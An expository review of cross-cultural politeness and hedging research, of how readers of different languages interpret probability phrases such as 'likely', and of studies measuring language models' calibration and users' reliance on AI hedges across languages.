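Brown and Levinson had already written that the application of their principles "differs systematically across cultures" and among groups within them, and they classed Japan as a culture oriented towards negative politeness. But this does not fully answer Matsumoto and Ide, because they questioned whether the wish to be left alone explains Japanese politeness, not how much politeness Japanese speakers show. Leech and Larina take a middle position in *Politeness: West and East*. They accept that politeness exists everywhere and varies by culture, but would not insist on universal principles.

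Researchers disagree even about the same language. Sifianou found the distinction between positive and negative face useful for comparing British and Greek politeness, while Pavlidou found it very hard to apply to Greek and German telephone calls. The categories are perhaps loose enough that the result depends on how an analyst uses them.

Ratings provide a firmer test of Brown and Levinson's fixed order of politeness strategies. Brown and Levinson rank hints as more polite than deferential requests, but Blum-Kulka's participants did not, in either Hebrew or English. The evidence therefore counts against this order in English as well as in languages very different from it. The general idea that people soften what might offend is much better supported.

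### How far questionnaires reflect real talk

Rose (1992), in *Method and scope in cross-cultural speech act research*, called the nine-step project the most ambitious of its kind to date, but noted that it covered western languages and relied on questionnaires. Rose therefore examined the method with requests in Japanese and English.

People probably respond to questionnaires differently from how they speak in conversation, because they have time to think, nobody replies, and a refusal has no consequences for them. They also have a blank line to fill with a request, when in real life they might decide not to ask. If people in one culture would stay silent more often than people in another, a questionnaire could hide the difference the researcher is looking for.

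People also convey politeness without words. In *More Than Words*, Ambady, Koo and colleagues (1996) studied linguistic and nonlinguistic politeness among Koreans and Americans. A warm tone can soften a blunt sentence, but a written questionnaire doesn't record tone.

These objections matter less when studying chatbots. Someone reading an answer on a screen sees no face and hears no voice, much like a participant rating a written sentence. Ratings may therefore predict reactions to written answers better than reactions to speech. They still don't capture what happens over many exchanges, as a reader gets used to a chatbot's phrasing.

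### Withholding information in Madagascar

Fieldwork avoids some of the problems with questionnaires because the researcher observes people who have real reasons to speak or keep quiet. It also produced the best-known challenge to the idea that people everywhere expect the same things from an answer.

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that speakers cooperate in conversation by following four maxims. They should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (Quantity), try to say what is true and have evidence for it (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear (Manner). Listeners use these expectations to work out what a speaker has left unsaid. If someone says that some of the guests left early, you normally conclude that not all of them did, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all." Hedges work in a similar way. "The train may be late" suggests that the speaker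 can't say for sure that it will be.

In 1976, the anthropologist Elinor Keenan argued that the maxim of Quantity did not hold among Malagasy speakers in Madagascar, who regularly gave less information than the other person needed. A man asked where his mother is may reply that she is either in the house or at the market. An English speaker would probably conclude that he doesn't know which, but Keenan reported that Malagasy listeners usually do not. New information is scarce and brings prestige to those who have it, so people are reluctant to give it away.

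Ellen Prince, who with colleagues distinguished approximators from shields, replied in *Grice and Universality* (1982) that frequently breaking a maxim is not the same as lacking it. Withholding information gives a man prestige only if his listeners notice that he could have said more, and to notice this they need some idea of how much an answer should contain.

Prince makes a similar argument about another of Keenan's examples. Someone asks how to open a door and hears that if one doesn't open it from the inside, it won't open. Logically, this doesn't imply that the door will open from the inside, since the reply would also be true of a door nailed shut. Yet the listener presumably concludes that it will. Prince argues that the maxim of Quantity can explain this inference in Malagasy just as it does in English.

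Prince's argument depends on an assumption about what the person at the door went away believing, because Keenan had not recorded it and Prince had no new evidence from Madagascar. Her reply is still persuasive about the maxim itself, particularly since Keenan also wrote that people observe it when the information is easy to get. But it does not refute Keenan's observation about the mother. When two listeners hear the same vague answer, one can infer that the speaker doesn't know and the other that the speaker is being discreet.

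Not everyone in the community speaks this way, either. In *Norm-makers, norm-breakers*, Keenan (1974) found that the community had a norm against affronting people directly, which women often broke. Women dominated situations that called for directness, while men dominated those that called for indirectness. A researcher who interviewed only men might have concluded that the whole community was indirect.

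In *The Case* (2008), Gunter Senft draws on 40 months of fieldwork among the Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea to question two of Grice's other maxims. The islanders normally speak *biga sopa*, which he translates as joking, lying or indirect speech, and which does not commit them to what they say. If a listener takes offence, the speaker can call the remark *sopa*, and etiquette then requires the listener not to be offended. Speakers can commit themselves by announcing, "Now I will speak true language!", but they rarely do so because direct speech can have serious consequences. In a few settings, such as lawsuits and counting yams at harvest, people expect the truth anyway.

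English speakers usually take a plain statement as a commitment and add a hedge to weaken it. According to Senft, a plain statement commits a Trobriand speaker to little, and speakers add a formula to commit themselves. If so, a translator who preserved every hedge and booster could still change how sure the speaker sounded. But Senft thinks that most of what Trobrianders say in *biga sopa* is probably true, and listeners can challenge a speaker or check with others. His account concerns conversation among people who know each other, and they might well read a timetable or a medical leaflet quite differently.

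### From requests to facts

None of these researchers had people from two cultures rate the same hedged factual claim for competence, honesty or politeness. We would need that experiment to show that one audience finds a hedged answer evasive while another finds it proper. Requests are an imperfect substitute, because softening a request does not usually change what the speaker wants. Someone who says "Could you possibly close the window?" wants the same thing as someone who says "Close the window." But "The road is possibly closed" gives different information from "The road is closed", and that difference may change which route a driver takes.

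We therefore cannot infer how people in a culture judge hedged facts from their preference for softened requests. An Australian who likes "I was wondering if you could possibly..." may still want to be told plainly when the last bus leaves. Blum-Kulka's point about effort may carry over better from requests to facts. A reader who sees "perhaps" has to work out whether the writer is unsure or merely tactful, and some readers may resent that work more than others.

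Politeness theory also gives a reason to separate factual answers that could offend from those that could not. The distance to the next town threatens nobody's face, so cultures should differ little in how politely they expect it to be stated. Telling someone that their business plan will fail, or that they have misremembered a date, is closer to criticism, so the cultural differences found with requests are more likely to appear there too. The French patients who heard tact in "possibly deaf" fit this pattern, but they were a single audience and so cannot show a difference between cultures. Chalupnik's comparison of Polish and British English covers criticisms as well as requests, so it is closer to such cases than most of this research.

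In a simple direct test, researchers could show readers in several countries the same answers in plain, hedged and boosted versions, and ask how competent, honest and polite the writer seems. They would need to compare how the hedge changes ratings within each group, not just the groups' average ratings. Suppose readers in one country rate the plain answer 5 for honesty and the hedged one 6, while readers in another rate them 4 and 5. The second group gives lower ratings, but the hedge adds one point in both. If the hedge instead added a point in one country and took one away in the other, the groups would disagree about whether hedging makes the writer seem more honest. The researchers should also ask readers how likely they think each claim is to be true, because two groups can like a hedge equally well and still infer different probabilities from it.

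## What probability words mean to readers in different languages

A verbal probability is a word or phrase for a degree of likelihood, such as "likely" or "almost certain". Researchers can measure what such a phrase means to readers more easily than whether it sounds polite. They show people the phrase, ask what percentage it conveys, and compare the answers between groups. Readers of different languages often give different percentages for phrases that translators treat as equivalent, though readers of the same language also disagree widely.

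Researchers usually look at the median, which is the middle answer, and the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the answers. Two groups can share a median of 70% for "likely" while the middle half runs from 65% to 75% in one group and from 50% to 90% in the other. A speaker who uses "likely" to mean 70% will give most of the first group roughly the right idea but mislead many people in the second.

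### The climate panel's scale

Much of this research uses phrases from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC gives each phrase a fixed range of probabilities and publishes its reports in six languages. Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, set out the 2007 scale in English and Chinese:

| English phrase | Chinese phrase | Intended probability |
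|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | *jīhū quèdìng* | over 99% |
| Very likely | *hěn kěnéng* | over 90% |
| Likely | *kěnéng* | over 66% |
| About as likely as not | *huòxǔ kěnéng* | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | *bù kěnéng* | under 33% |
| Very unlikely | *hěn bù kěnéng* | under 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | *jīhū bù kěnéng* | under 1% |

Some of the ranges overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". The Chinese version has a more serious problem. It uses *bù kěnéng*, literally "impossible", for anything under 33%, but the weaker *jīhū bù kěnéng*, "almost impossible", for anything under 1%. When Harris and colleagues tested *bù kěnéng* on Chinese students, 51% took it to mean a probability of zero. They concluded that the official translation was wrong and used *bù dà kěnéng* ("not very likely") for "unlikely" in their comparisons.

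### Chinese and British readers

In their first study, Harris and colleagues compared 110 first-year psychology students in London with 84 in the Chinese city of Jinan. The median age in both groups was 19. The students imagined an expert using each phrase about a future event, then gave the number from 0 to 100 that best matched it. They saw no sentences about the climate and no table of intended ranges.

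The Chinese students' median answers were 50% for "likely", 70% for "very likely" and 86.5% for "virtually certain", all well below what the IPCC intends. The typical Chinese student took *kěnéng* ("likely") to mean an even chance, the same as the phrase for "about as likely as not". British students also gave numbers closer to 50% than the IPCC intends, but the gap was smaller. Excluding "about as likely as not", the British answers were on average 32 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 20 for the Chinese answers.

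The Chinese students also disagreed more with one another. Their interquartile range averaged about 26 points across the seven phrases, compared with 13 for the British students, although this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only 6% of the Chinese students and 37% of the British students put all seven phrases in the IPCC's order. Only two of the 110 British students gave a number inside the intended range for every phrase.

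Students at two universities might differ for reasons unrelated to language, so Harris and colleagues repeated the study with 80 people in Hyde Park in London and 105 in a park in Jinan. The Chinese medians for "likely" and "very likely" were the same as before, and the median for "virtually certain" was 80%. Chinese answers were again closer to 50%, differing from it by an average of 19 points, compared with 24 for British answers. This gap was smaller than the one between the students, and it became statistically uncertain after adjustment for age, gender and education. A gap of about ten points remained in an analysis of both studies together that adjusted for age, gender and type of sample.

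The park study also found two phrases that British participants interpreted more vaguely than Chinese participants did. For "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely", the British answers were closer to 50% and more spread out. The researchers overheard one British participant say she would give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded like a very positive word. Chinese participants were significantly more likely than British ones to interpret "very unlikely" as the IPCC intends. The large, consistent difference between the countries was at the upper end of the probability scale.

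Harris and colleagues did not separate the effects of culture from those of translation, and they accept that better Chinese phrases may exist. They cite Lau and Ranyard (1999), whose Chinese participants used *kěnéng* for probabilities from 20% to 95%. A word with such a broad range is a poor choice for "over 66%", whatever its readers' culture. These participants also produced fewer probability phrases than the English-speaking participants, so finding a better word may be difficult.

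### One vague word or a vaguer language

If Chinese readers interpreted every phrase as closer to 50%, better translations would not help much. Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison (2022), in *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?*, tested many more phrases, with 50 native speakers each of Arabic, English, French, German and Mandarin. Participants imagined drawing one of 100 tiles at random and winning a prize if it was orange. They coloured in the number of tiles that matched each of up to 18 phrases describing their chance of winning. A game of chance is useful because people have no prior opinion about the answer, whereas they may have one about the climate.

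Mandarin speakers coloured in 22 fewer tiles than English speakers for "probable", translated as *kěnéng*. They also coloured in 24 fewer for "likely" and 25 fewer for "probably", which were translated differently. But they coloured in 13 more tiles than English speakers for "highly likely" and 14 fewer for "chances are slight". Both of these answers were further from 50% than the English speakers' answers, which is the opposite of what a general pull towards the middle would produce.

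The translations explain the results better. Several everyday Chinese words cover much of the range between "possibly" and "probably", so a translator who uses one for "likely" weakens the claim. The same thing happened in European languages. The translators rendered "likely" as *möglich* in German and *possible* in French, both of which mean "possible". German readers coloured in 26 fewer tiles, and French readers 20 fewer, than English speakers did for "likely". German speakers did not differ significantly from English speakers on *wahrscheinlich*, the translation of "probable", so the result for *möglich* is not evidence that Germans are cautious readers.

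The English phrases were especially difficult to translate into Mandarin. Three native speakers translated the 18 phrases independently, and all three agreed on only one. For eight phrases, they produced three different translations. The three French translators all agreed on eight phrases, and the three German translators also agreed on eight. Other Mandarin speakers whom Rakotondravony and colleagues consulted suggested that a group of English words may correspond to a group of interchangeable Mandarin words, without fixed pairs.

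The researchers also reversed the task by showing the tiles and asking for the best phrase. When 40 of the 100 tiles were orange, Arabic speakers chose 15 different phrases, while Mandarin speakers chose seven. On average, Mandarin speakers used fewer phrases per picture than any other group, which suggests they agreed well about which phrase to use. The result depends partly on the list of phrases they were given, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese speakers are generally less precise about probability.

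In all five languages, people tended to give a phrase a more extreme meaning when colouring in tiles to match it than when choosing it to describe a picture. For example, they coloured in very few tiles for "almost no chance", but also chose that phrase for pictures with more orange tiles. Because the same person can use a phrase one way and read it another, a developer could not learn exactly what readers understand by "likely" from records of how writers use it, even within one language.

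### A survey in 17 languages

In the largest international survey, about 11,000 people in 24 countries read eight sentences from IPCC reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". The survey had 25 samples and covered 17 languages. For each sentence, participants gave their best estimate of the probability the authors meant, and the lowest and highest values the authors might have meant. Budescu and three colleagues published the survey in 2014, and *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises it.

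In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most people took "very likely" to mean about 70%. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) cites his research as finding average estimates of 62% for "very likely" and 41% for "very unlikely". The IPCC intends these phrases to be at least 80 points apart, but those averages are 21 points apart.

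Arithmetic explains part of this pull towards the middle. When a phrase is meant for probabilities below 10%, readers can overestimate it by much more than they can underestimate it, so even random errors raise the average. A few people who misread "very unlikely" as a strong claim, like the woman in Hyde Park, can raise it a lot. Medians are less sensitive to such answers, which is one reason to prefer them. But errors by a minority cannot explain the median of 70% for "very likely" in Jinan, because at least half of the participants there gave 70% or less.

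Budescu stresses how similar the pattern was across languages, while Harris and colleagues stress a difference between two countries. These findings are compatible because readers everywhere can understate strong phrases even if readers of Chinese understate some of them more. Budescu also found that interpretations became more similar across languages when the IPCC's ranges accompanied the words, so they must have differed without them.

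The two studies also presented the phrases differently. Budescu's participants read each phrase in a sentence about the climate, and even those who saw no ranges in the sentences had access to the IPCC's table. A sentence's topic gives readers another clue to the probability, and the table gives them all the same reference point. Both could make language matter less than it did for Harris's participants, who saw isolated phrases. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that adding sentences and a table might have changed their cross-cultural result. Chatbot users also read "likely" in a sentence, but without a table, so neither study quite matches their situation.

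### Accountants reading in their own language and in English

To separate the effect of translation from that of the reader's background, a study needs some people to read the original phrases in a second language. Doupnik and Richter included such readers in *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, which used phrases from international accounting standards. Accountants in many countries have to apply the same standards, so if they interpret "probable" differently, they could produce different accounts for similar companies.

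American accountants assigned percentages to the English phrases. One group of German-speaking accountants did the same, and another assigned percentages to the official German translations. The Americans and the first German-speaking group read the same wording, so comparing them tests the effect of the readers' background. Comparing the two German-speaking groups tests the effect of translation.

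Doupnik and Richter found that the German speakers differed significantly from the Americans on nine of the 16 English phrases, giving lower percentages for seven of the nine. They call this a language-culture effect and report that it was more widespread than the effect of translation. Nationality alone seemed to matter little, since accountants from Germany, Austria and Switzerland gave much the same answers for the German phrases. However, the study included just eight Austrians, so it would have detected only a large difference between them and the others.

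The two effects can cancel out, as they do with "virtually certain". It meant 91.8% on average to the Americans but 86.2% to the German speakers who read it in English. Its German translation, *so gut wie sicher*, meant 91.9% to German-speaking readers. The translation therefore conveyed the Americans' meaning to German readers better than the original English did.

Either culture or fluency could have caused the lower figure, because the German speakers were reading a foreign language and may have understood "virtually" as a weaker word than native speakers do.

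A single English word may have several translations of different strength. The German version of the accounting standards uses both *voraussichtlich* and *wahrscheinlich* for "likely", and Doupnik and Richter found that German-speaking accountants interpreted the two words differently. Neither interpretation differed significantly from how Americans interpreted "likely", perhaps because the two fell on either side of it or because the comparisons were too insensitive to detect a difference. The standards also contain three translations of "no longer probable", and only one, *voraussichtlich nicht mehr*, conveyed about the same probability as the English.

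### Phrases with the same number but a different message

To improve translations, Rakotondravony and colleagues propose pairing phrases by the percentages readers give them instead of by dictionary meaning, and they tried this on their own data. This method would have caught the problem with *möglich*. But two phrases with the same percentage can lead readers to different conclusions, so it would not guarantee that the paired phrases convey the same message.

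"There is a small possibility of a flood" draws attention to the chance of a flood, while "a flood is unlikely" draws attention to the chance that it won't happen. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues studied this difference in eight experiments with 4,150 participants in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one experiment with 481 UK residents, participants took "unlikely" to mean 24% on average and "a small possibility" to mean 19%. When asked to complete the sentence with a reason, 97% of those who saw "unlikely" chose a reason why the flood would not happen, such as the area being far from the river, compared with 20% of those who saw "a small possibility".

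The wording also affected whether people thought experts disagreed with each other. Participants imagined a climate scientist describing a large temperature rise in a televised discussion. When the scientist called the rise "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with the other experts, compared with 22% when the scientist said there was "a small possibility" of it. People often use "unlikely" to contradict someone who seems too confident, so readers may take it as an objection.

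In a later experiment, Juanchich and colleagues asked 802 people how many scientists out of 100 would agree with a projection that global warming would reach 3°C. The average answer was 42 when the projection called this "unlikely", 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability". The numerical range had about the same effect as the positive phrase, "a small probability". The wording affected perceived agreement less when a projection went beyond what participants already expected.

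All of these participants lived in the UK, so the experiments cannot show whether the effect varies by language. It might, because languages differ in which low-probability phrases contain a negative. Some evidence suggests that reading in a foreign language weakens the effect. In *The directionality of uncertainty expressions and the foreign language effect*, students making accounting judgements were less influenced by positive or negative phrasing in a foreign language than in their own. Milczarski, Borkowska and Białek (2025), in *No evidence of risk aversion or foreign language effects*, found no effect of using a foreign language on willingness to take risks in gambles described with probability words. This does not contradict the first result, because they did not study the direction of the phrasing.

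A translator who replaces a negative phrase with a positive one might preserve the percentage but make a warning sound more urgent. To check a translation properly, researchers would have to ask readers both what percentage the phrase conveys and what reasons they expect to follow it.

### Putting numbers beside the words

One remedy is to print the numerical range beside the phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu and his colleagues tested this by randomly assigning participants to two groups. The first read the IPCC's sentences as published, with access to the table of ranges, and the second saw the relevant range beside the phrase every time. The share of estimates inside the IPCC's range for "very likely" was about 19% in the first group and 37% in the second. For "very unlikely", it was about 16% and 32%. The second group also distinguished the phrases better and gave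 narrower ranges for their intended meaning.

These improvements are large, and every sample improved. But even with "greater than 90%" printed in the sentence, over 60% of the estimates for "very likely" fell outside that range. Some participants may have given their own view of the climate claim instead of the intended meaning, while others may have distrusted the number or paid little attention to it. Repeating the test with neutral facts, such as the chance of drawing an orange tile, would help separate these explanations.

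Another option is to change the ranges to suit readers. Budescu and other colleagues built a scale from the percentages that Americans said they attached to the four phrases in daily use. When they applied it to the estimates that Australian and British participants had given for the IPCC's sentences, about 40% fell inside the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own. Most estimates still fell outside because no single set of ranges can suit all readers when they disagree with one another. The test also covered only English speakers. Given the results for *kěnéng*, a Chinese scale would need its own ranges or a different word.

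Harris and colleagues recommend adding numbers because they need no translation. In Chinese, "unlikely" became "impossible", but "over 66%" would have kept its meaning. The main objection is that an exact figure can suggest more precision than the speaker has, which is one reason people prefer to express uncertainty in words. A range avoids much of this problem. Budescu suggests giving each phrase a default range and letting authors narrow it when the evidence allows, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)".

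How much numbers improve reader-side calibration depends on who is reading. If 70% of the claims that a chatbot calls "likely" are true, the word closely matches how American accountants interpret it, since they gave it an average of 71% in Doupnik and Richter's study. But if the chatbot used *kěnéng* for the same claims in Chinese, the typical student in Jinan would expect only half of them to be true. Writing "70%" in both languages should bring the two readers' estimates closer together. Most of the benefit would go to the Chinese reader, so a test on English speakers alone would underestimate the value of adding numbers.

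### Confidence in numbers

Giving probabilities as numbers cannot correct a speaker's overconfidence. If a speaker says "90%" but is right only 70% of the time, readers who understand the number will still expect too many correct answers.

To compare overconfidence across cultures, researchers have to ask questions with known answers, record how sure each person is as a percentage, and compare average confidence with the share of correct answers. The questions must be about equally hard for both groups, because people who find a test harder may look more overconfident even if their habits of judgement are the same. Studies of probability phrases can't show which group is more overconfident, because they measure how people interpret someone else's confidence. A student in Jinan who takes "very likely" to mean 70% might still say she is 95% sure of her own answers and be wrong about half of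 them.

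## How language models hedge in different languages and how users respond

Researchers can test a language model for overconfidence as they would a person, by asking it questions with known answers, and they can repeat the same questions in dozens of languages. Most of the models tested this way are better calibrated in English than in other languages. Finding out whether a model's wording suits its readers is harder, because researchers have to show people answers in more than one language and see which ones they accept.

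### Confidence before it becomes words

A language model writes text piece by piece, assigning a probability to every possible next piece at each step. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can look up the probability of each option and treat the highest as the model's confidence. If the highest is 0.8, for option C, the model's confidence is 80%, however it words its answer.

To measure calibration, they sort the answers into bands of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that are right. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

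error = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a model is 90% confident in half its answers and gets 70% of those right. It is 60% confident in the other half and gets 60% of those right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 points and zero, so the calibration error, which is the average gap, is 10 points.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, measured this error for eight families of open models in more than 100 languages. Their most striking result comes from LLaMA3, which Meta aligned mainly in English. On exam questions that human translators had adapted from English into 14 of the other languages, its error averaged 23.1%, compared with 4.6% in English.

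That fivefold gap is the widest of the eight. Qwen3, whose developers trained it on text in 119 languages, had an error of 12.1% in English and 13.7% in the other languages. Its predecessor Qwen2.5, trained on 29 languages, had errors of 15.8% and 21.2%, so broader training may help, although Qwen3 also had twice as much training text. Olmo3 did slightly worse in English than in the other languages. The amount of text in a language also seems to matter, since LLaMA3's confidence scores were generally better in languages with more pages on the web. The earlier *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (2023), however, found that differences in grammar between languages affected calibration more than the amount of training text did.

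A large calibration error can come from overconfidence or underconfidence, so a developer cannot tell from its size whether a model needs more hedges or fewer. LLaMA3 was mostly underconfident outside English, while Aya, a multilingual model, was overconfident in every language tested, including English. If their wording followed their internal confidence, LLaMA3 would hedge too much in Hindi and Aya too little. In Chinese, however, at least some of LLaMA3's error must have come from overconfidence. The error was 41.9%, but the model answered only 23.1% of the questions correctly, so its confidence could not have been 41.9 points too low on average.

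A low calibration error can also be misleading. LLaMA3's lowest error outside English was 8.2%, in Yoruba, but it got only 27.4% of the questions right there, barely better than guessing among four options. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 58% of the time in Yoruba and 80% of the time in English. A developer who used these confidence scores to decide where to hedge in Yoruba would often hedge the wrong claims.

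Some of the missing information may be in the model's earlier layers. A model passes text through a stack of layers, and researchers normally take its confidence from the last one. Zhou and colleagues found that for most languages other than English, a layer shortly before the last gave better-calibrated confidence. They suspect that English-heavy training adapts the final layer to English at the expense of other languages. Averaging the confidence scores from the better layers reduced calibration error without retraining.

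Researchers who ask a model to check its own answer can choose separate languages for the question, the answer and the instruction to check it. A company might, for example, use an English instruction to check Hindi answers. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) varied the three separately, using six languages and ten open models. They asked each model whether its own answer was true and took the probability of the word "True" as its confidence.

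Changing only the language of the checking instruction could not affect accuracy, because the answers stayed the same, but it changed the average calibration error by up to four percentage points. French instructions gave the lowest error, and Korean or Chinese ones the highest. In one extreme case, a correct French answer received a confidence of 1.00 with English or French instructions and less than 0.001 with Chinese or Hindi ones. The labels "True" and "False" stayed in English throughout, which may have contributed to these differences. The average error was between 27% and 37% on all three sets of questions, so a four-point change is small by comparison.

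Yeom and colleagues also found faults in the translated exam questions, which come from the same collection as those in the 15-language test. Their reviewers found major defects in 2 of 24 English questions, but as many as 10 of 24 in Chinese and Hindi. Some fractions had turned into dates. A model that answers a garbled question sensibly may still be marked wrong, which makes it look less accurate and more overconfident. Such faults could exaggerate Aya's error outside English, but they cannot explain why LLaMA3 seemed underconfident there, because they would make it look less underconfident.

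None of these measurements involves the words a user reads. Yeom and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Krause and colleagues in which models answered trivia questions less accurately in Hindi and Amharic but did not hedge those answers. To compare wording properly, researchers need a way to make a model produce hedges and boosters in every language.

### How sure GPT-4o sounds in five languages

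Language models seldom add a hedge or booster to a factual answer unless asked, so Rathi and colleagues wrote prompts to elicit them. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, five with confident phrases and five with uncertain ones. They used the phrases that ten speakers of the prompt's language had suggested most often. OpenAI's GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 then answered 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, repeating the full set three times with different examples each time.

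For each language, three people rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and the researchers grouped the ratings into weak (hedges, such as "It could be"), moderate (such as "It is most likely") and strong (boosters, such as "It is definitely"). Hedges made up 59% of GPT-4o's phrases in Japanese, but about 4% in English and 9% in French. Boosters made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin.

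Rathi and colleagues conclude that the model broadly follows the norms of each language. Their case is good for Japanese, where they cite several linguists who found frequent hedging, but weaker for German and Mandarin. Clyne found that German academics hedge more than English-speaking ones, and the Chinese economists in Gai and Wang's corpus used almost as many hedges per booster as their British and American colleagues. Academic articles are a poor guide to how people answer quiz questions, but they provide no reason to expect 80% boosters in Mandarin.

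The figures also depend on how each group of raters classified particular phrases. The Japanese raters treated *X da to omou* ("I think it is X") as weak, while the French and German raters treated the equivalent phrases as moderate. Four of GPT-4o's five most common Japanese hedges contain *to omou*, so the 59% might have been far lower if the Japanese raters had used the French standard. The German raters treated "It is probably X" as weak, whereas "It is likely X" counted as moderate in English. These phrases may really differ in strength between languages, in which case a higher share of hedges in Japanese does not mean that GPT-4o expressed more doubt by any common standard.

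GPT-4o often failed to include a usable phrase at all, and the researchers left those answers out. This affected some languages much more than others:

| GPT-4o | English | French | German | Japanese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a usable phrase | 29% | 89% | 55% | 77% | 23% |
| Errors among all answers | 19% | 24% | 22% | 23% | 24% |
| Errors among boosted answers | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% | 18% |

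The 80% for Mandarin therefore describes fewer than a quarter of the answers. As a share of all answers, boosters are most common in German, at about 29%, followed by Mandarin at 19% and English at 12%. We cannot tell how GPT-4o would have marked the remaining questions if it had followed the instructions, and those questions may have been easier or harder than the others.

In every language, GPT-4o was wrong less often when it used a booster than it was overall, so its boosters carried some information. They were least reliable in Mandarin, where 18% of boosted answers were wrong. Part of the difference from English arises because the model makes more mistakes in the other languages. But boosters were also associated with a smaller proportional drop in errors than in English. In English, the error rate was 19% overall and 11% for boosted answers, which is about two-fifths lower. In Mandarin,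 it was 24% overall and 18% for boosted answers, about a quarter lower.

The Llama models did much worse. Of the larger model's boosted answers, 36% were wrong in English, 53% in Japanese and 66% in German, and neither model was noticeably more accurate when it sounded sure. Their German results look suspicious, though. The smaller Llama model got 23% of the German questions right, which is no better than guessing, while the LLaMA3 model that Zhou and colleagues tested got 44% right on similar questions. In English the two were almost level, at 59% and 61%. Rathi and colleagues used machine translation for German, which may have damaged some questions. Translation errors cannot be the only cause, because the smaller model also did badly on Japanese questions that people had checked, getting 31% right against 43% for Zhou and colleagues' model.

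### When bilingual readers accept an answer

Rathi and colleagues then tested how people respond to these phrases. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all with advanced English. They reused 60 of the hardest geography questions on the quiz site Sporcle from an earlier study in English, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). A participant might see "What is the capital of Malawi?" followed by the start of an AI's reply, "It is most likely", without the answer itself. The participant then chose between using the AI's response and looking the answer up later.

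Because the replies left out the answer, participants had little to judge by except the wording. In all four languages, they relied less on hedged replies than on boosted ones, so the hedges worked as warnings. But the same people relied more on Japanese phrases than on English ones at every level of strength. Participants relied less on German boosters than on English ones, and French phrases had roughly the same effect as English ones.

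To estimate how often a user would accept a wrong answer, the researchers multiplied two rates, the share of boosted replies that people relied on and the share of GPT-4o's boosted answers that were wrong:

- English: 66.34% × 11.26% = 7.47%
- Japanese: 78.91% × 14.85% = 11.72%

By this measure, the risk in Japanese is nearly 1.6 times the risk in English. The risk is 8.71% in French and 9.55% in German. For the smaller Llama model, the risk ranges from about 25% in English to 55% in Japanese.

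The model accounts for more of the gap between English and Japanese than the readers do. If people had relied on Japanese boosters only as much as on English ones, the Japanese risk would still be 66.34% × 14.85%, or 9.85%. A developer could reduce the model's part of the gap by making it more accurate in Japanese or more selective with boosters, without knowing anything about Japanese readers.

The calculation covers only boosted answers, which were a minority in Japanese. To find the risk across all answers, one would multiply how often the model uses each type of phrase by how often it is then wrong and how often people rely on it, then add up the results. In English, boosted answers that are wrong and that people accept make up 42% × 7.47%, or 3.1%, of all marked answers. In Japanese, boosters made up at most 41% of the phrases, which would give up to 4.8%. If they made up only a quarter,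 the result would be 2.9%, slightly below the English figure. Wrong answers that people accept despite a hedge would add to the total in both languages. Rathi and colleagues argue that frequent hedging in Japanese does not protect users because they discount the hedges, but supporting that claim requires the total across all types of phrase.

The idea is reasonable, since people who encounter *to omou* all day may stop treating it as a sign of doubt. But the phrases may also have differed in strength between languages, because participants did not compare translations of the same phrases. For each language, the researchers chose five hedges, five boosters and 15 moderate phrases from the models' output and wrote five plain replies by hand. If the Japanese hedges were mostly versions of "I think it is X" and the English ones mostly versions of "It could be X", we would expect people to rely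 more on the Japanese ones, whatever their habits. Showing readers pairs of phrases that other people had matched for strength would help separate these explanations.

If participants had simply trusted answers more in Japanese, plain replies should have shown the same increase. Rathi and colleagues report it only for replies with a marker, which somewhat supports their view that the phrases themselves work differently.

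The reliance rate for English boosters is an average over all three groups of bilinguals, but the Japanese rate comes from one group, so the 12.6-point difference between the rates is not the difference within the Japanese group. Comparing one group's rate with the English average can mislead. The French rate of 54.54%, for example, is far below that average, even though the researchers found that French speakers treated phrases in both languages much alike.

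The two rates also come from different tasks. The error rate comes from multiple-choice exam questions, and the reliance rate comes from questions about obscure capitals, where people had good reason to accept help. Someone who sees a complete answer on a familiar subject may notice that it is wrong, however confident it sounds, but multiplying the rates assumes that this never happens. The products could easily be too high for real use, though the languages might still rank in the same order.

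The reliance experiment omits Mandarin, the language with the largest share of boosters, because the models produced too few Mandarin hedges to test. The models' answers date from September 2024 to February 2025, and newer models may use quite different phrases. This affects the error rates most, because people's reactions to *to omou* probably change more slowly than chatbots do.

### How American users respond to "I'm not sure"

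Experiments in English show more fully what a hedge does, because participants saw whole answers and researchers recorded their decisions. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people in the United States answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some answered without AI, and the others saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four. In one group, half of the replies began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

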